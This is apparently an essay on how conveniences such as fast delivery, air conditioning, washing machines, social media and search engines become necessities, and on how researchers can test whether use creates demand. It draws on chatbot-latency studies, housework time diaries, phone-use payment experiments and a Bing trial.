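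On both services, slower replies made people less likely to continue. On compar:IA, doubling the wait reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23 percent. But compar:IA users tolerated longer delays than WildChat users. The typical compar:IA visitor waited 26 seconds, and the wait made almost no difference unless it was among the longest fifth. In WildChat, where the typical reply took six seconds, most of the drop occurred between the fastest tenth of replies and the rest.

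This could be because people who are used to quick answers are less tolerant of small delays, or because the two services attracted different people. Compar:IA visitors had come to compare two models, and many were students, while WildChat users wanted help with something of their own. Chen and colleagues didn't compare users with different histories on the same service, so their results show that waiting puts users off, but not whether past speed makes them less willing to wait.

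People also sometimes prefer slower answers. Compar:IA sometimes replayed a stored answer almost instantly instead of showing a model writing a new one. Excluding ties, the same text won 57 percent of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that gradual text seems to have taken more effort or is easier to read. Chatbot users are also used to gradual text, so some of them may have been reacting to an unfamiliar pace. If so, a reference point can make an answer seem too fast as well as too slow, and the formula would need another term.

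In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used an assistant that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began to answer. Those who waited 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7) than the other two groups did (6.1). The delay had no detectable effect on how many prompts people sent, but they were being paid to finish set tasks, which gave them a reason to continue.

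People seem to want faster replies when they talk with an animated character. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the agents that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5. Someone asking for help with an essay may take a pause as a sign of thought, but find the same pause awkward in a chat. So people don't appear to apply the same standard of speed to every task, which is some reason to doubt that quick replies in one place make them impatient everywhere.

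It is harder to tell whether fast AI changes what people expect of each other. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) speculates that people used to chatbots may come to expect their colleagues to be more agreeable, rather than faster, and it does not test the idea. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Einav Hart and others in which people who replied faster were more likely to be hired. That gives everyone a reason to reply quickly whether or not anyone has become less patient, as with the parents and the school-play lamp.

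### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies randomly assigned some people to get used to a faster service and then gave them the same wait as everyone else. An experiment on prices shows how to do this. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, randomly set different prices on more than 800 vending machines for three to six months, and then put the same discounted prices on all of them. Any difference between the machines in the second stage had to come from what customers had paid in the first. Xu reports that past prices affected demand. Purchases also fell immediately after a price increase and then recovered, an adjustment that Google's users did not show.

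A retailer could do the same with time. Suppose it delivers to many towns in four days, then gives a random half of them free next-day delivery for a year. Afterward, households in every town can choose free four-day delivery or pay a fee for next-day delivery, with the fee varying at random between households. If 30 percent of households offered a $4 fee pay it in the towns that had fast delivery, and only 20 percent do in the others, the year of fast delivery has increased demand for speed. The retailer would have to count everyone who was a customer at the start, because the least patient people in the slow towns might leave during the year, and counting only those who stayed would make the slow towns look more patient than they were.

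That result alone could have several explanations. To narrow them down, the retailer should tell every household how often its couriers arrive on time, so that both groups start the second stage with similar beliefs about reliability. It should also keep some randomly chosen households in the fast towns on four-day delivery during the first year. If these households become as eager for speed as their neighbours, the cause is probably something in the town, such as closed shops or new expectations, rather than personal experience of fast delivery.

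To test whether the reference point has moved, the researchers could send every household a small item that nobody needs urgently, such as a free notebook, have it arrive after four days, and ask how long the wait felt. A family that has stopped keeping spare light bulbs might pay for next-day delivery because it keeps running out, but it has no practical reason to mind waiting for a notebook. If households that have had a year of fast deliveries say the wait felt longer than the others do, their sense of normal has moved. Repeating the test every few months would show whether it moves back.

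The retailer could probably run a trial on this scale. *Delay Information in Virtual Queues* describes a ride-sharing company that randomly varied the waiting times it announced, but not the actual waits, across 1,425,745 rides. The retailer would find it harder to keep half its towns on slow delivery for a year while competitors offered them faster delivery.

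## How do comforts and conveniences become necessities?

People can come to depend on a convenience without becoming less patient, like the family that no longer keeps spare light bulbs. A convenience has become a necessity, in the sense used here, when going without it leaves a person worse off than if the product had never existed. Before air conditioning, office workers in a hot city had unpleasant summers, but they often had a shaded veranda, light clothes and an afternoon rest. An office worker whose air conditioning fails today may have none of these.

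The sociologist Elizabeth Shove (2002), in *Converging Conventions of Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience*, traces how controlled indoor temperatures became a necessity. Once engineers could control the temperature of a room, they had to decide what it should be. The American air-conditioning industry used laboratory studies to define a narrow "comfort zone" that no natural climate could reliably provide, so every town became a possible market. Engineers wrote the zone into standards that now govern buildings around the world. People got used to such rooms and dressed for them, and the equations behind the main American standard assume that everybody wears the equivalent of a business suit. Builders left out older means of keeping cool, such as verandas, overhanging eaves and through-draughts, and in 1999 Mexico banned another, the siesta, in government offices.

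People's bodies and habits adapted to air conditioning, the standard for an acceptable room rose, employers began to expect work all afternoon, and older ways of keeping cool disappeared. Someone who turned off their air conditioner for a few summers might get used to the heat again, but they couldn't bring back the siesta on their own. Shove compares this to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Her account is plausible, but she gives few measurements of what people felt or wanted. Historians of housework have more figures and have argued about them for decades.

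### Why washing machines did not shorten washday

In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as such women had about 50 years earlier. She estimated that they spent 55 hours a week on it, compared with 26 for women with paid jobs. In those 50 years, millions of homes had acquired running water, vacuum cleaners and washing machines.

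The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained how comforts and conveniences become necessities in her book *More Work for Mother* (1983) and in "Less Work For Mother?", a later article in *Invention & Technology*. Many households, including some very poor ones, used to pay a laundress or send their clothes to a commercial laundry. Once a family owned an electric washer, the housewife could do the work at home without pay. Laundresses and commercial laundries lost their customers, and the housewife took on a job she hadn't had before.

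The vacuum cleaner arrived just as domestic servants were becoming scarcer, their number falling from 98.9 per thousand Americans in 1900 to 58.0 in 1920. In 1918 General Electric advertised that its vacuum cleaner, unlike a maid, wouldn't quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. Immigration restrictions explain much of the later decline in servants, so the machine probably didn't drive them away, but it made it easier to expect the woman of the house to do their work.

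Standards rose in families that had never had household help. Housewives who used to beat the rugs twice a year now vacuumed them every week. They changed both sheets on a bed instead of moving the top one to the bottom, and teenagers put on clean underwear every day instead of every weekend. The average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964. The machines still removed most of the drudgery, and Cowan thought nobody who had washed a sheet by hand would want to go back.

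The car became necessary in another way. Once enough customers could drive to the shops, butchers, bakers and grocers stopped delivering, and doctors stopped making house calls. A family without a car was then worse off than it had been when nobody had one. One researcher estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. The lamp customer's great-grandmother may well have had most of her shopping brought to the door, so next-day delivery partly restores a service that the car displaced.

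### Appliances or germs?

In *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2000) argues instead that women did more housework because they had learned, or at least come to believe, that it kept their families alive.

In a simplified version of his model, which leaves out whether she likes the work, a housewife keeps cleaning until

b × (true health benefit of another hour) = value of an hour's leisure,

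where b measures how far she believes in the benefit. If b is 0, she thinks dirt has nothing to do with disease. If b is 1, she judges the effect correctly, and if it is above 1 she exaggerates it. Suppose another hour of scrubbing really brings $2 worth of health, and she values an hour's rest at $1.50. With b at 0.5 the scrubbing seems to be worth only $1, so she rests. With b at 1 she scrubs. With b at 2 she will go on scrubbing until the true benefit of another hour has dropped to 75 cents, and would have been better off sitting down sooner.

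Mokyr describes how scientists and reformers convinced households that cleaning protected their health. From the 1830s, statisticians gathered evidence that dirt and disease went together. In the 1850s John Snow and William Budd traced cholera and typhoid to water, and in 1878 investigators identified milk as a carrier of diphtheria. Germ theory then gave families a specific reason to fear an unwashed floor. Mokyr suspects that frightening messages about germs led some women to clean more than was good for them.

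Mokyr preferred this explanation because it involves learning rather than a change of taste. Like Stigler and Becker, he distrusted explanations that rely on changed preferences. The timing gives his view some support. In Dutch household budgets, the share of married women who worked fell from 55 percent in 1886–87 to 26 percent in 1910–11, and there are signs of a similar decline in other countries. One would expect such a decline if new beliefs made housework seem more valuable. Electric appliances can hardly have caused it, since it began before most families could buy them. But the records of women's work from this period are poor, and rising wages for husbands could have had the same effect.

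Fear of germs explains less of what happened later. According to Shove, American households ran an average of 156 loads of washing in 1950 and 392 around the end of the century, by which time vaccines and antibiotics had made infection much less frightening. In Britain, the share of washing done at 90°C or above fell from 25 to 7 percent in thirty years, which would be odd if people were washing more to kill germs. Market researchers found that people now wanted their clothes to be fresh. One interviewee described an item that wasn't dirty or smelly but "just really wanted freshening in my mind".

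Shove doubts that any of this amounts to a rise in standards, because people have become less strict about some things, such as boiling, and more particular about others, such as scent. That is fair if the question is how clean the clothes are, but counting loads seems a reasonable way to tell whether a freshly washed shirt every day has become a requirement.

### What the time diaries show

Cowan and Mokyr both tried to explain why housework had not declined, but some economists thought that housewives' hours had fallen by about 42 a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, checked the original sources and found that this estimate came partly from a misused table. A 1917 dissertation had put housewives' own work at 56 hours a week, but the economist Stanley Lebergott had used its figure of 102 hours for the whole household, including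 servants and relatives.

Ramey estimates that married women without jobs did 58 hours of housework a week in 1900 and 52.5 in 1960. Her method attributes the whole decline to changes in the number and age of children and in women's education. It assumes that appliances had no effect, so it can't prove that they had none. But its figure for 1960 is close to what a national survey found in 1965, and in data from the 1920s, women with electricity and plumbing spent about as long on housework as women without them. In small towns in Mississippi in 1943, black and white homemakers both did about 53 hours a week, though only two of the 39 poorest black families had a kitchen sink. Women with such different equipment presumably got very different amounts done in the same time.

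Ramey also points out that economic theory does not imply that cheaper household machines will shorten hours of housework. A cheaper machine should free some time for paid work if it easily replaces labour, but it can increase the time people spend on housework if it is useful mainly with somebody to run it.

Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, recovered many of the original diaries from the 1920s and 1930s and compared them with modern ones. Contrary to Vanek, they find that women's cooking and cleaning time has declined steadily, and that more time spent on childcare and shopping has only partly offset the decline. They attribute most of the changes to behaviour rather than to family size or paid jobs, and in part to labour-saving technology. Ramey's figures up to 1965 show a similar shift, from food and clothing to shopping, travel and running the household.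 Cowan therefore seems to have been right about the car and the shops, but her claim that appliances saved no time looks too strong.

The largest decline in housework came after 1965, the year of Vanek's latest survey. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* found that between 1965 and 2010 housework fell by 6.8 hours a week among American women with jobs and by 16.6 hours among those without. Women taking jobs can't explain the decline among those without them. Men took over some of the work. Ramey estimates that they did 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. But women's hours fell sharply in homes that still had carpets and washing machines, which suggests that the standards of the 1950s were reversible.

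### Getting used to warm rooms

Time diaries record what people did, but not whether they would have minded a dirtier house. Preferences about temperature are easier to study because some people move between warm and cold homes and can say how they feel about both.

Since the 1950s, Chinese cities north of the Huai River have had district heating, which supplies many buildings from a central source, while cities to the south have not. In winter, homes in the northern cities stay at around 20°C, while many southern ones are between 8 and 14°C. *Indoor climate experience, migration, and thermal comfort expectation in buildings* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2018) analysed 4,411 responses, mostly from people in their twenties, to an online survey run over two winters. Of the respondents, 988 had always lived in the north and 1,616 in the south, while 1,138 had moved north and 669 south.

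Among people who had stayed where they were, 71 percent of northerners and 60 percent of southerners found their homes comfortable in winter. The gap is small for such a large difference in temperature. Most southerners were comfortable even though 74 percent of their answers described their homes as slightly cool, cool or cold.

Only 30.4 percent of northerners in their first year in the south were comfortable, compared with 58.9 percent of those who had lived there for more than four years. Between 72.5 and 82.6 percent of southerners who had moved north were comfortable, however long ago they had moved. Luo and colleagues conclude that people get used to comfort much faster than they get used to losing it.

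The movers' comfort ratings in the north don't quite establish that their standards had risen, because a person with very modest standards would also find a room at 20°C comfortable. To find out, one would have to put the movers back in a cold room. (The same goes for people who get used to a patient chatbot and then return to human company, as discussed in a later section.) In the survey, people who had moved north rated the southern homes they remembered −0.42 for comfort on a scale from −3 to 3, while southerners who had stayed rated southern homes 0.20. Living in warm rooms may have made the movers less tolerant of cold ones, or people who hated cold rooms may have been more likely to move.

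Luo and colleagues also calculated a "demand factor", which compares how often people are uncomfortable when they describe a room in the same words. An average respondent scores 1. Lifelong northerners scored 1.13 and lifelong southerners 0.80. People who moved north reached roughly the northern score within a year, while the score of those who moved south fell slowly over more than four years. The demand factor comes closer to measuring a standard, but it gives every description the same weight, however few people chose it. Lifelong northerners answered "cold" only 14 times, and 95 percent of these answers counted as uncomfortable, compared with 64 percent for southerners. For the mildest cold answer, which was much more common, the figures were nearly the same, at 44 and 41 percent. The lifelong northerners were also older than the other groups.

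People may adapt to the cold even more slowly than the survey suggests, because it may have missed some of those who adapted least. Luo and colleagues compared recent arrivals with people who had arrived earlier, rather than following the same people over time, and northerners who couldn't stand the south may have left before their fourth winter. To keep the groups distinct, they also excluded people in the south who had radiators or underfloor heating, which would have removed any northerner who dealt with the cold by installing radiators.

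Nobody measured the temperature in these homes, and people reported only a general impression of the winter. Luo and colleagues cite a study of a British student hall where room temperatures were measured. Students from warm climates had rooms 2.3°C warmer on average than students from cool ones. Past experience therefore seems to affect the temperatures people choose as well as what they say about them, although students from different countries may also differ in other ways.

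People don't take quickly to every change. Northern homes are dry in winter and southern ones are damp, and people who moved in either direction preferred the humidity they had grown up with. Southerners probably took to the heating quickly because it was pleasant from the first day.

### Quitting alone or together

Much of the disadvantage of not using social media comes from other people using it, whereas heating is useful even to a person who lives alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the effect for social media with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments to encourage honest answers.

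Researchers asked students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists usually treat figures like these as the value users get from a product. The researchers then described a plan in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate together, and said they would carry it out if they recruited two-thirds of the students there. On average, users were willing to pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, off TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. By this measure, 64 percent of TikTok users and 48 percent of Instagram users were worse off because the product existed.

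Both answers make sense together. Call the average TikTok user's well-being zero if all the participating students are off the app. Then the answers imply:

- using it along with everyone else = −$28
- staying off it while everyone else uses it = −$28 − $59 = −$87.

A student who joins is $59 better off than one who holds out, but still $28 worse off than if they had all stayed away. People can therefore buy or use a product without being glad that it exists. Their choice shows only that they prefer using it to being the one person without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "collective trap", and it doesn't require weak willpower or a changed taste. The students may want what they always wanted, to be included, just as the parent with the school-play lamp wanted not to let the class down. Users most often said they stayed on the apps for fear of missing out.

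Students without a TikTok account would have paid an average of $67 to have the others deactivate, which is in the same range as the $87 above. But TikTok users said they would still want an average of $40 to quit if the other participants were being paid to quit too, which is harder to explain by exclusion alone. Taken literally, this means that a student would be happiest keeping the app while their classmates gave it up. Some students may have disapproved of how their classmates spent their time.

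The researchers tried to rule out a general dislike of phones or technology companies by repeating the experiment with navigation apps, and found that people wanted those to exist. The results could still reflect a dislike of TikTok in particular. Students also thought the large Instagram deactivation had only about a 45 percent chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely valued the product's existence even less. These apps had been part of student life for years when the students answered, so their wish to be rid of TikTok doesn't show what they would have wanted if it had never existed.

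Similar traps may exist for goods that people buy partly for status. In a separate survey, 44 percent of people who had bought themselves luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex said they would prefer a world without any of them, as did 69 percent of people who owned none. Of iPhone owners, 91 percent said they would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. These questions were hypothetical and respondents had nothing at stake, so their answers are weaker evidence than the students' valuations.

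## How can a study show that use created the demand?

People who used TikTok last month are much more likely to use it this month than people who didn't. One would expect this if using the app makes people want it more, but also if some people like TikTok, others don't, and using it doesn't change how much anyone likes it. A company's usage records can look almost the same in both cases.

Economists first met this problem in other subjects, including employment. Women who had worked in the past were more likely to work in the future, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gave two possible reasons. Working might change a woman's skills, wages or preferences, making her more likely to work than an otherwise identical woman who had not worked. Heckman called this true state dependence. Or some women might always have been more likely to work, for reasons researchers hadn't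 measured, and their past jobs had no effect on whether they worked later. He called this spurious state dependence.

For a service that people either use or don't use on a given day, a simple version of his formula is

chance that person i uses it today = αᵢ + γ × (1 if they used it yesterday, 0 if they didn't).

Here αᵢ is the person's fixed taste for the service, and γ is the effect of using it the day before. Use creates demand only if γ is above zero. A positive γ could come from habit formation, but also from learning or the bother of switching to something else.

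### A habit that isn't there

Suppose there are 1,000 people and γ is zero, so use has no effect on anyone. Half of them are enthusiasts who use the service on 90 percent of days, and the other half use it on 10 percent. Yesterday 450 enthusiasts and 50 others used it. Today 405 of those enthusiasts and five of those others use it again, which is 410 of yesterday's 500 users, or 82 percent. The 500 people who didn't use it yesterday were 50 enthusiasts and 450 others. Today 45 from each group use it, which is 90 out of 500, or 18 percent.

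Using the service has no effect on the chance of using it the next day, but an analyst who ignored differences in taste would conclude that it raises that chance by 64 percentage points.

Now suppose that the service really is habit-forming and γ is 0.2. Enthusiasts use it with a probability of 70 percent after a day without it and 90 percent after a day with it. For everyone else the figures are 10 and 30 percent. Once this population settles down, yesterday's users come back with a probability of 82.5 percent, and yesterday's non-users turn up with a probability of 17.5 percent. These figures are almost identical to the first population's, yet here a fifth of all use would disappear if the habit did. (People use the service on half of all days, and without the habit they would use it on 40 percent.)

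Researchers can tell the two populations apart by following the same people over time. In the first, an enthusiast has a 90 percent chance of using the service whatever they did the day before, while in the second, a person's chance depends on what they did the day before. Heckman therefore insisted on giving each person their own α. Using a more elaborate model in his own study, he found that past work did make later work more likely among married women past their childbearing years. Methods that accounted poorly for differences between women greatly overstated this effect. The effect was weak among younger women.

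### What a person's history can't settle

Estimating each person's tastes separately requires a long record of their choices, and researchers often have only a short one. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, study 47,933 soft drink purchases by 8,100 American households, about six each. Households bought the same category as last time in 59 percent of cases, with 66 percent doing so after a cola and 49 percent after a citrus drink. Six purchases are too few to estimate precisely how much one household likes cola.

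Their method avoids the problem by using the order of the purchases. Suppose a household buys cola three times out of six, and prices don't change. If its taste is fixed and past purchases have no effect, every order of those purchases is equally likely, whether the colas come in a row or alternate with other drinks. We can then learn about the household's taste only from the total. If each cola makes the next one more likely, runs of cola should be more common. Researchers can therefore learn about γ by comparing different orders of the same choices, without estimating anyone's taste. But they still can't tell whether γ reflects habit or the cost of switching.

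Runs can also appear because tastes drift for reasons unrelated to the product. Heckman illustrated this with urns of red and black balls, where drawing a red ball stands for taking a job. In one version, drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn, so working makes later work more likely. In another, somebody replaces some of the balls at random after every draw, whatever colour was drawn, and this also produces runs of red.

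The lamp customer might order next-day parcels constantly in the months after having a baby and then stop. The order history would look as if a habit had formed and faded. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) points out that the sequence of people's choices can show that fixed tastes don't explain them, but can't by itself show whether past choices or changing tastes are responsible. Heckman's data suggested that the unmeasured influences on women's employment drifted over time.

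### What random assignment changes

Researchers could randomly assign the same 1,000 people, paying 500 to use the service for a day and 500 to go without. Each group would contain about 250 enthusiasts. The next day, everyone is free to choose again. If γ is zero, about 250 people in each group use the service, and the 64-point gap disappears. If γ is 0.2, about 300 (60 percent) of those paid to use the service use it again, compared with 200 (40 percent) of those paid to go without. The difference between these two rates equals γ.

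A lottery also deals with drifting tastes, because who wins is unrelated to who is about to have a baby. The trials of AI assistants in a later section rely on the same logic.

Researchers have to measure demand after the payments end, because before then they would mostly be measuring how people respond to money. They also have to count everyone they assigned, including those who turned the offer down, for the same reason that the retailer in the delivery trial has to count customers who leave.

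### Paying people to put down their phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment of this kind on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. An app on each phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged a combined 153 minutes a day. The study counts all of this as social media use, although 44 of those minutes were spent in web browsers.

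The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others, a reduction of 39 percent. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

Since a lottery decided who got the offer, differences in taste can't explain this result. Using social media less for three weeks made people use it less afterwards, so γ was above zero. Similarly, the Google users still searched less after the company removed its delay.

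When the researchers asked participants to predict their future use, their forecasts of how long the effect would last were about right. They also learned of the payments three weeks in advance, so a person who took full account of the habit would have begun cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. But the participants' reduction in advance was only about 12 percent of what the researchers' model predicts for such a person.

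It is less clear why the effect lasted. Allcott and colleagues mention habits set off by cues, online friendships that lapse when people neglect them, and learning that people later forget. The decline from 19 minutes to 12 fits a returning habit, because people who had simply discovered that they didn't miss Facebook would presumably have continued not to miss it.

The participants' friends also kept posting. The students' answers about TikTok suggest that the effect might have been larger if whole groups of friends had cut down together.

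### Paying to be stopped

A separate lottery gave 60 percent of the participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Once they reached a limit, the phone closed the app, and most could not override this immediately. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 89 percent at some point set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, though about half of that time went to other apps on the phone.

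On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is behavioural evidence of a second-order preference, which screen time alone would not have revealed. However, 42 percent said they already used their phones the right amount.

### Where the 31 percent comes from

The study is best known for its estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. A self-control problem here means using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. No group in the experiment reduced its use by 31 percent because of the limits. The figure comes from a model that combines the results of the limits and the payments. In its simpler version,

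daily use in hours = (A + T + H − p) ÷ 2.68.

A is the ordinary appeal of the apps, T is temptation in the moment, H is the added appeal from past use, and p is the price, which is normally zero. All four are measured in dollars per hour.

The researchers estimated the parts in turn:

1. The payments worked like a price of $2.50 an hour and reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours. Dividing 2.50 by 0.93 gives 2.68. This means that a charge of $1 an hour would reduce use by about 22 minutes a day.
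2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day. A charge of $1.09 an hour would have done the same, so T is $1.09.
3. The 56-minute reduction was followed by reductions of 19 and then 12 minutes. From this pattern the model infers that each minute less in one three-week period leads directly to 0.34 minutes less in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on. These add up to about 0.49.

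Now imagine removing temptation for good. Use falls by 24 minutes. The weaker habit takes away about 12 more, those 12 take away another six, and the total approaches

24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day,

which is 31 percent of 153.

For this estimate, the researchers assumed that demand responds linearly to price, that the pull of past use fades at a constant rate, and that people ignore how today's use affects what they will want later. The last assumption is close to how the participants behaved. The researchers also assumed that limits remove temptation completely. If limits remove only part of it, the true figure is higher, so this assumption makes the estimate conservative.

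The most important assumption is that habits weaken in the same way whether a payment or a time limit reduces use. The whole step from 24 minutes to 48 depends on it. If it were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits may respond differently to them. The 16 percent reduction they observed directly is therefore much better supported than the 31 percent.

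Separately from the 31 percent figure, the same model gives an estimate of how much social media use was created by earlier use. If past use had no effect on current use, and temptation stayed the same, people would use the apps 75 minutes a day less, or about half as much. This estimate is closer to the question of whether use shapes preferences, but it is also more speculative, because it extrapolates from a few weeks of moderately lower use to what people would do with no accumulated habit.

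In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress that a habit doesn't necessarily make people worse off, since it may reflect learning or investment that benefits them. They also show that participants vary widely around the average. Self-control problems account for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

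The brief also lists reasons for caution about applying the results today. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were at home more, and before short-video feeds had spread to most platforms. Participants were adults with an average age of 34, so the data don't cover children. The researchers also guided people through setting their limits, and a tool hidden in a settings menu would probably have less effect. But adjusting the sample to better match the American adult population made the estimate larger.

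### Paying people to try another search engine

A person who keeps using a product may be attached to it, or may just never have tried the alternative. Google handles about 90 percent of web searches worldwide, and its defenders and critics disagree about how much of this reflects what people want. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested several explanations at once. They recruited American desktop users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches for two months, ending with 1,461 people, 96 percent of whom used Google. They divided the Google users into four groups by lot:

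- The control group received instructions about bookmarks, which had nothing to do with search.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got step-by-step help with setting it.
- The paid use group got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Microsoft's Bing for two weeks. Afterwards they made the same active choice, with the same help.
- The changed default group got an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody asked them to choose again.

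Active choice made hardly any difference, raising Bing's share of searches from 0.7 to 1.9 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) put the increase at 1.1 percentage points. Paying people to use Bing had a large effect. Of those who switched for the money, 33 percent stayed with Bing when they made their choice two weeks later, after the payments had ended.

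The 33 percent and the 1.9 percent aren't directly comparable, because people who accept a few dollars to use Bing probably disliked it less to begin with. A fair comparison includes everyone in each group, even people who refused the money. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22 percent of searches in the paid use group and 2.5 percent in the active choice group, a difference of 19.5 points. Bing's share in the paid use group had been about 60 percent during the two paid weeks. If the offer had no effect on people who refused it, the difference means that about a third of those who tried Bing stayed because they had tried it. This is close to the original 33 percent, so selection seems to have mattered little here.

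In the changed default group, 81 percent accepted the offer. Among those who went through with it, Bing's share was still 66 percent after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months.

### Separating switching costs, learning and inattention

Each explanation predicts a gap between a different pair of groups.

The control and active choice groups hardly differed in the end. If many Google users had wanted Bing but found the settings a nuisance, help with the settings would have led them to switch, and the gap between the groups would have been large. In the researchers' model, switching costs less than a cent for each two-week period.

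The active choice and paid use groups made the same decision with the same help. The only difference was that most of the paid use group had just spent two weeks using Bing. The large gap between the groups' choices therefore measures the effect of that experience, which Allcott and colleagues interpret mainly as learning.

To measure inattention, the researchers compared the changed default and paid use groups. Many people in both had used Bing, but only the paid use group had to choose a search engine again. After four weeks, Bing had 40 percent of searches in the changed default group and 22 percent in the paid use group. Part of this gap arose because more people accepted a two-day trial than a two-week one. But even among those who switched, Bing's final share was higher in the changed default group, at 46 percent compared with 35 percent. In the researchers' model, this remaining difference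 is due to inattention, and they estimate that 34 percent of users never reconsider their default.

Users' inattention can be detected only when the default is a search engine they don't want. The active choice group couldn't have revealed it, because most inattentive Google users prefer Google and still pick it when made to choose.

People may keep using a product after a trial without having come to prefer it. Among those in the changed default group who were still using Bing two months after a two-day trial, 42 percent said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38 percent said that they wanted to keep using Bing.

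### Why staying need not mean a changed taste

The people who stayed with Bing after an active choice had at least thought about it. Their tastes may still have been the same as before. Of those who answered a survey about their reasons, 66 percent said that Bing was better than they had expected, which is learning. But 57 percent said that they had got accustomed to it, which sounds more like habit, and they could give both reasons. (People's own explanations have problems of their own, which the next section takes up.)

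Ratings also provide evidence for learning. On a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better), people who accepted the $10 offer moved from −1.43 to about −0.90. The researchers also paid some Bing users to try Google. Afterwards, these users made 16 percent of their searches on Google, compared with 18 percent for Bing users who had only made an active choice. If two weeks with any search engine created an attachment to it, the paid group should have used Google more than the other group did. Presumably they already knew what Google was like. But the study included only 65 such people, and some may have been used to Google from years before.

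Another result from the experiment fits less well with learning. For a random half of the people who received the $10 offer, the researchers' software reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, so that the least relevant came first. These people's overall rating of Bing rose by only 0.16 points, compared with 0.54 for people who saw the normal order. Yet Bing's share of their searches was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. If people stayed mainly because they had learned that Bing's results were good, we might expect the reversed order to have driven more of them away. However, the data are also consistent with a drop of up to nine percentage points.

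Trying Bing also changed its value to people only slightly. Before trying it, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have needed to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, according to the model. Afterwards, the figure was $2.99. This 21-cent drop changed so many people's behaviour because many had been almost indifferent between Bing and Google, which shows that a slight shift in preference can cause a large shift in behaviour.

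In an appendix, Allcott and colleagues rework the model on the assumption that people had formed a habit and learned nothing. They then consider a policy under which every browser starts with Bing and later asks users to choose. In one version, people stay accustomed to Google while getting used to Bing. In the other, they lose their familiarity with Google in the meantime. Google's share falls from 89 to 74 percent in both versions, but the average user gains 12 cents a year from the policy in the first and loses $2.30 in the second. The kind of habit therefore matters for judging whether people are better off, but not for predicting market share.

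A longer experiment could help separate learning from habit. Researchers could move the people who stayed with Bing back to Google for six months and then offer the choice again. A habit should have faded by then, while most people would still remember that Bing was better than they had thought. Another group could receive good information about Bing without using it. If they became as likely to choose Bing as the people who had used it, learning would be enough to explain the result.

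### When nobody can draw lots

Researchers can't easily assign people to a climate or a city, so they sometimes compare people who have moved with others who share their new surroundings but have different pasts. The survey of Chinese migrants between heated and unheated homes used this method. If past experience matters, new arrivals should differ from long-time residents at first and gradually become more like them.

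Companies also often introduce a service in one place before another, as the American clothing retailer did when its second warehouse sped up deliveries in the west. To learn whether use increases demand, researchers would have to wait until both places had the same service, as in the imagined delivery trial.

A staggered roll-out can also capture changes that payments to scattered individuals miss, such as shops closing and teachers expecting things sooner, because its baseline is closer to one in which nobody nearby has the service. However, companies usually decide where to start, and they may well choose places where demand is already growing.

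| Design | What it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal: pay a random group to use less, then stop paying, as Allcott and colleagues did with phones | Whether lower use now reduces demand later, and how quickly demand recovers | What people would want if they had never used the product; effects that depend on friends cutting down too; whether habit, learning or lapsed contacts explain the result |
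| Paid exposure: pay a random group to try a product, then let everyone choose, as Allcott and colleagues did with Bing | The effect of experience on later choices, provided that the comparison group gets the same choice and the same help | Whether people learned something, formed a habit or changed their taste; the effect of years of use |
| Movers: compare people with different pasts who now live in the same conditions | Whether past surroundings still affect what people want, and how long adjustment takes | Differences between people who move and people who don't; those who leave again; other changes that come with moving |
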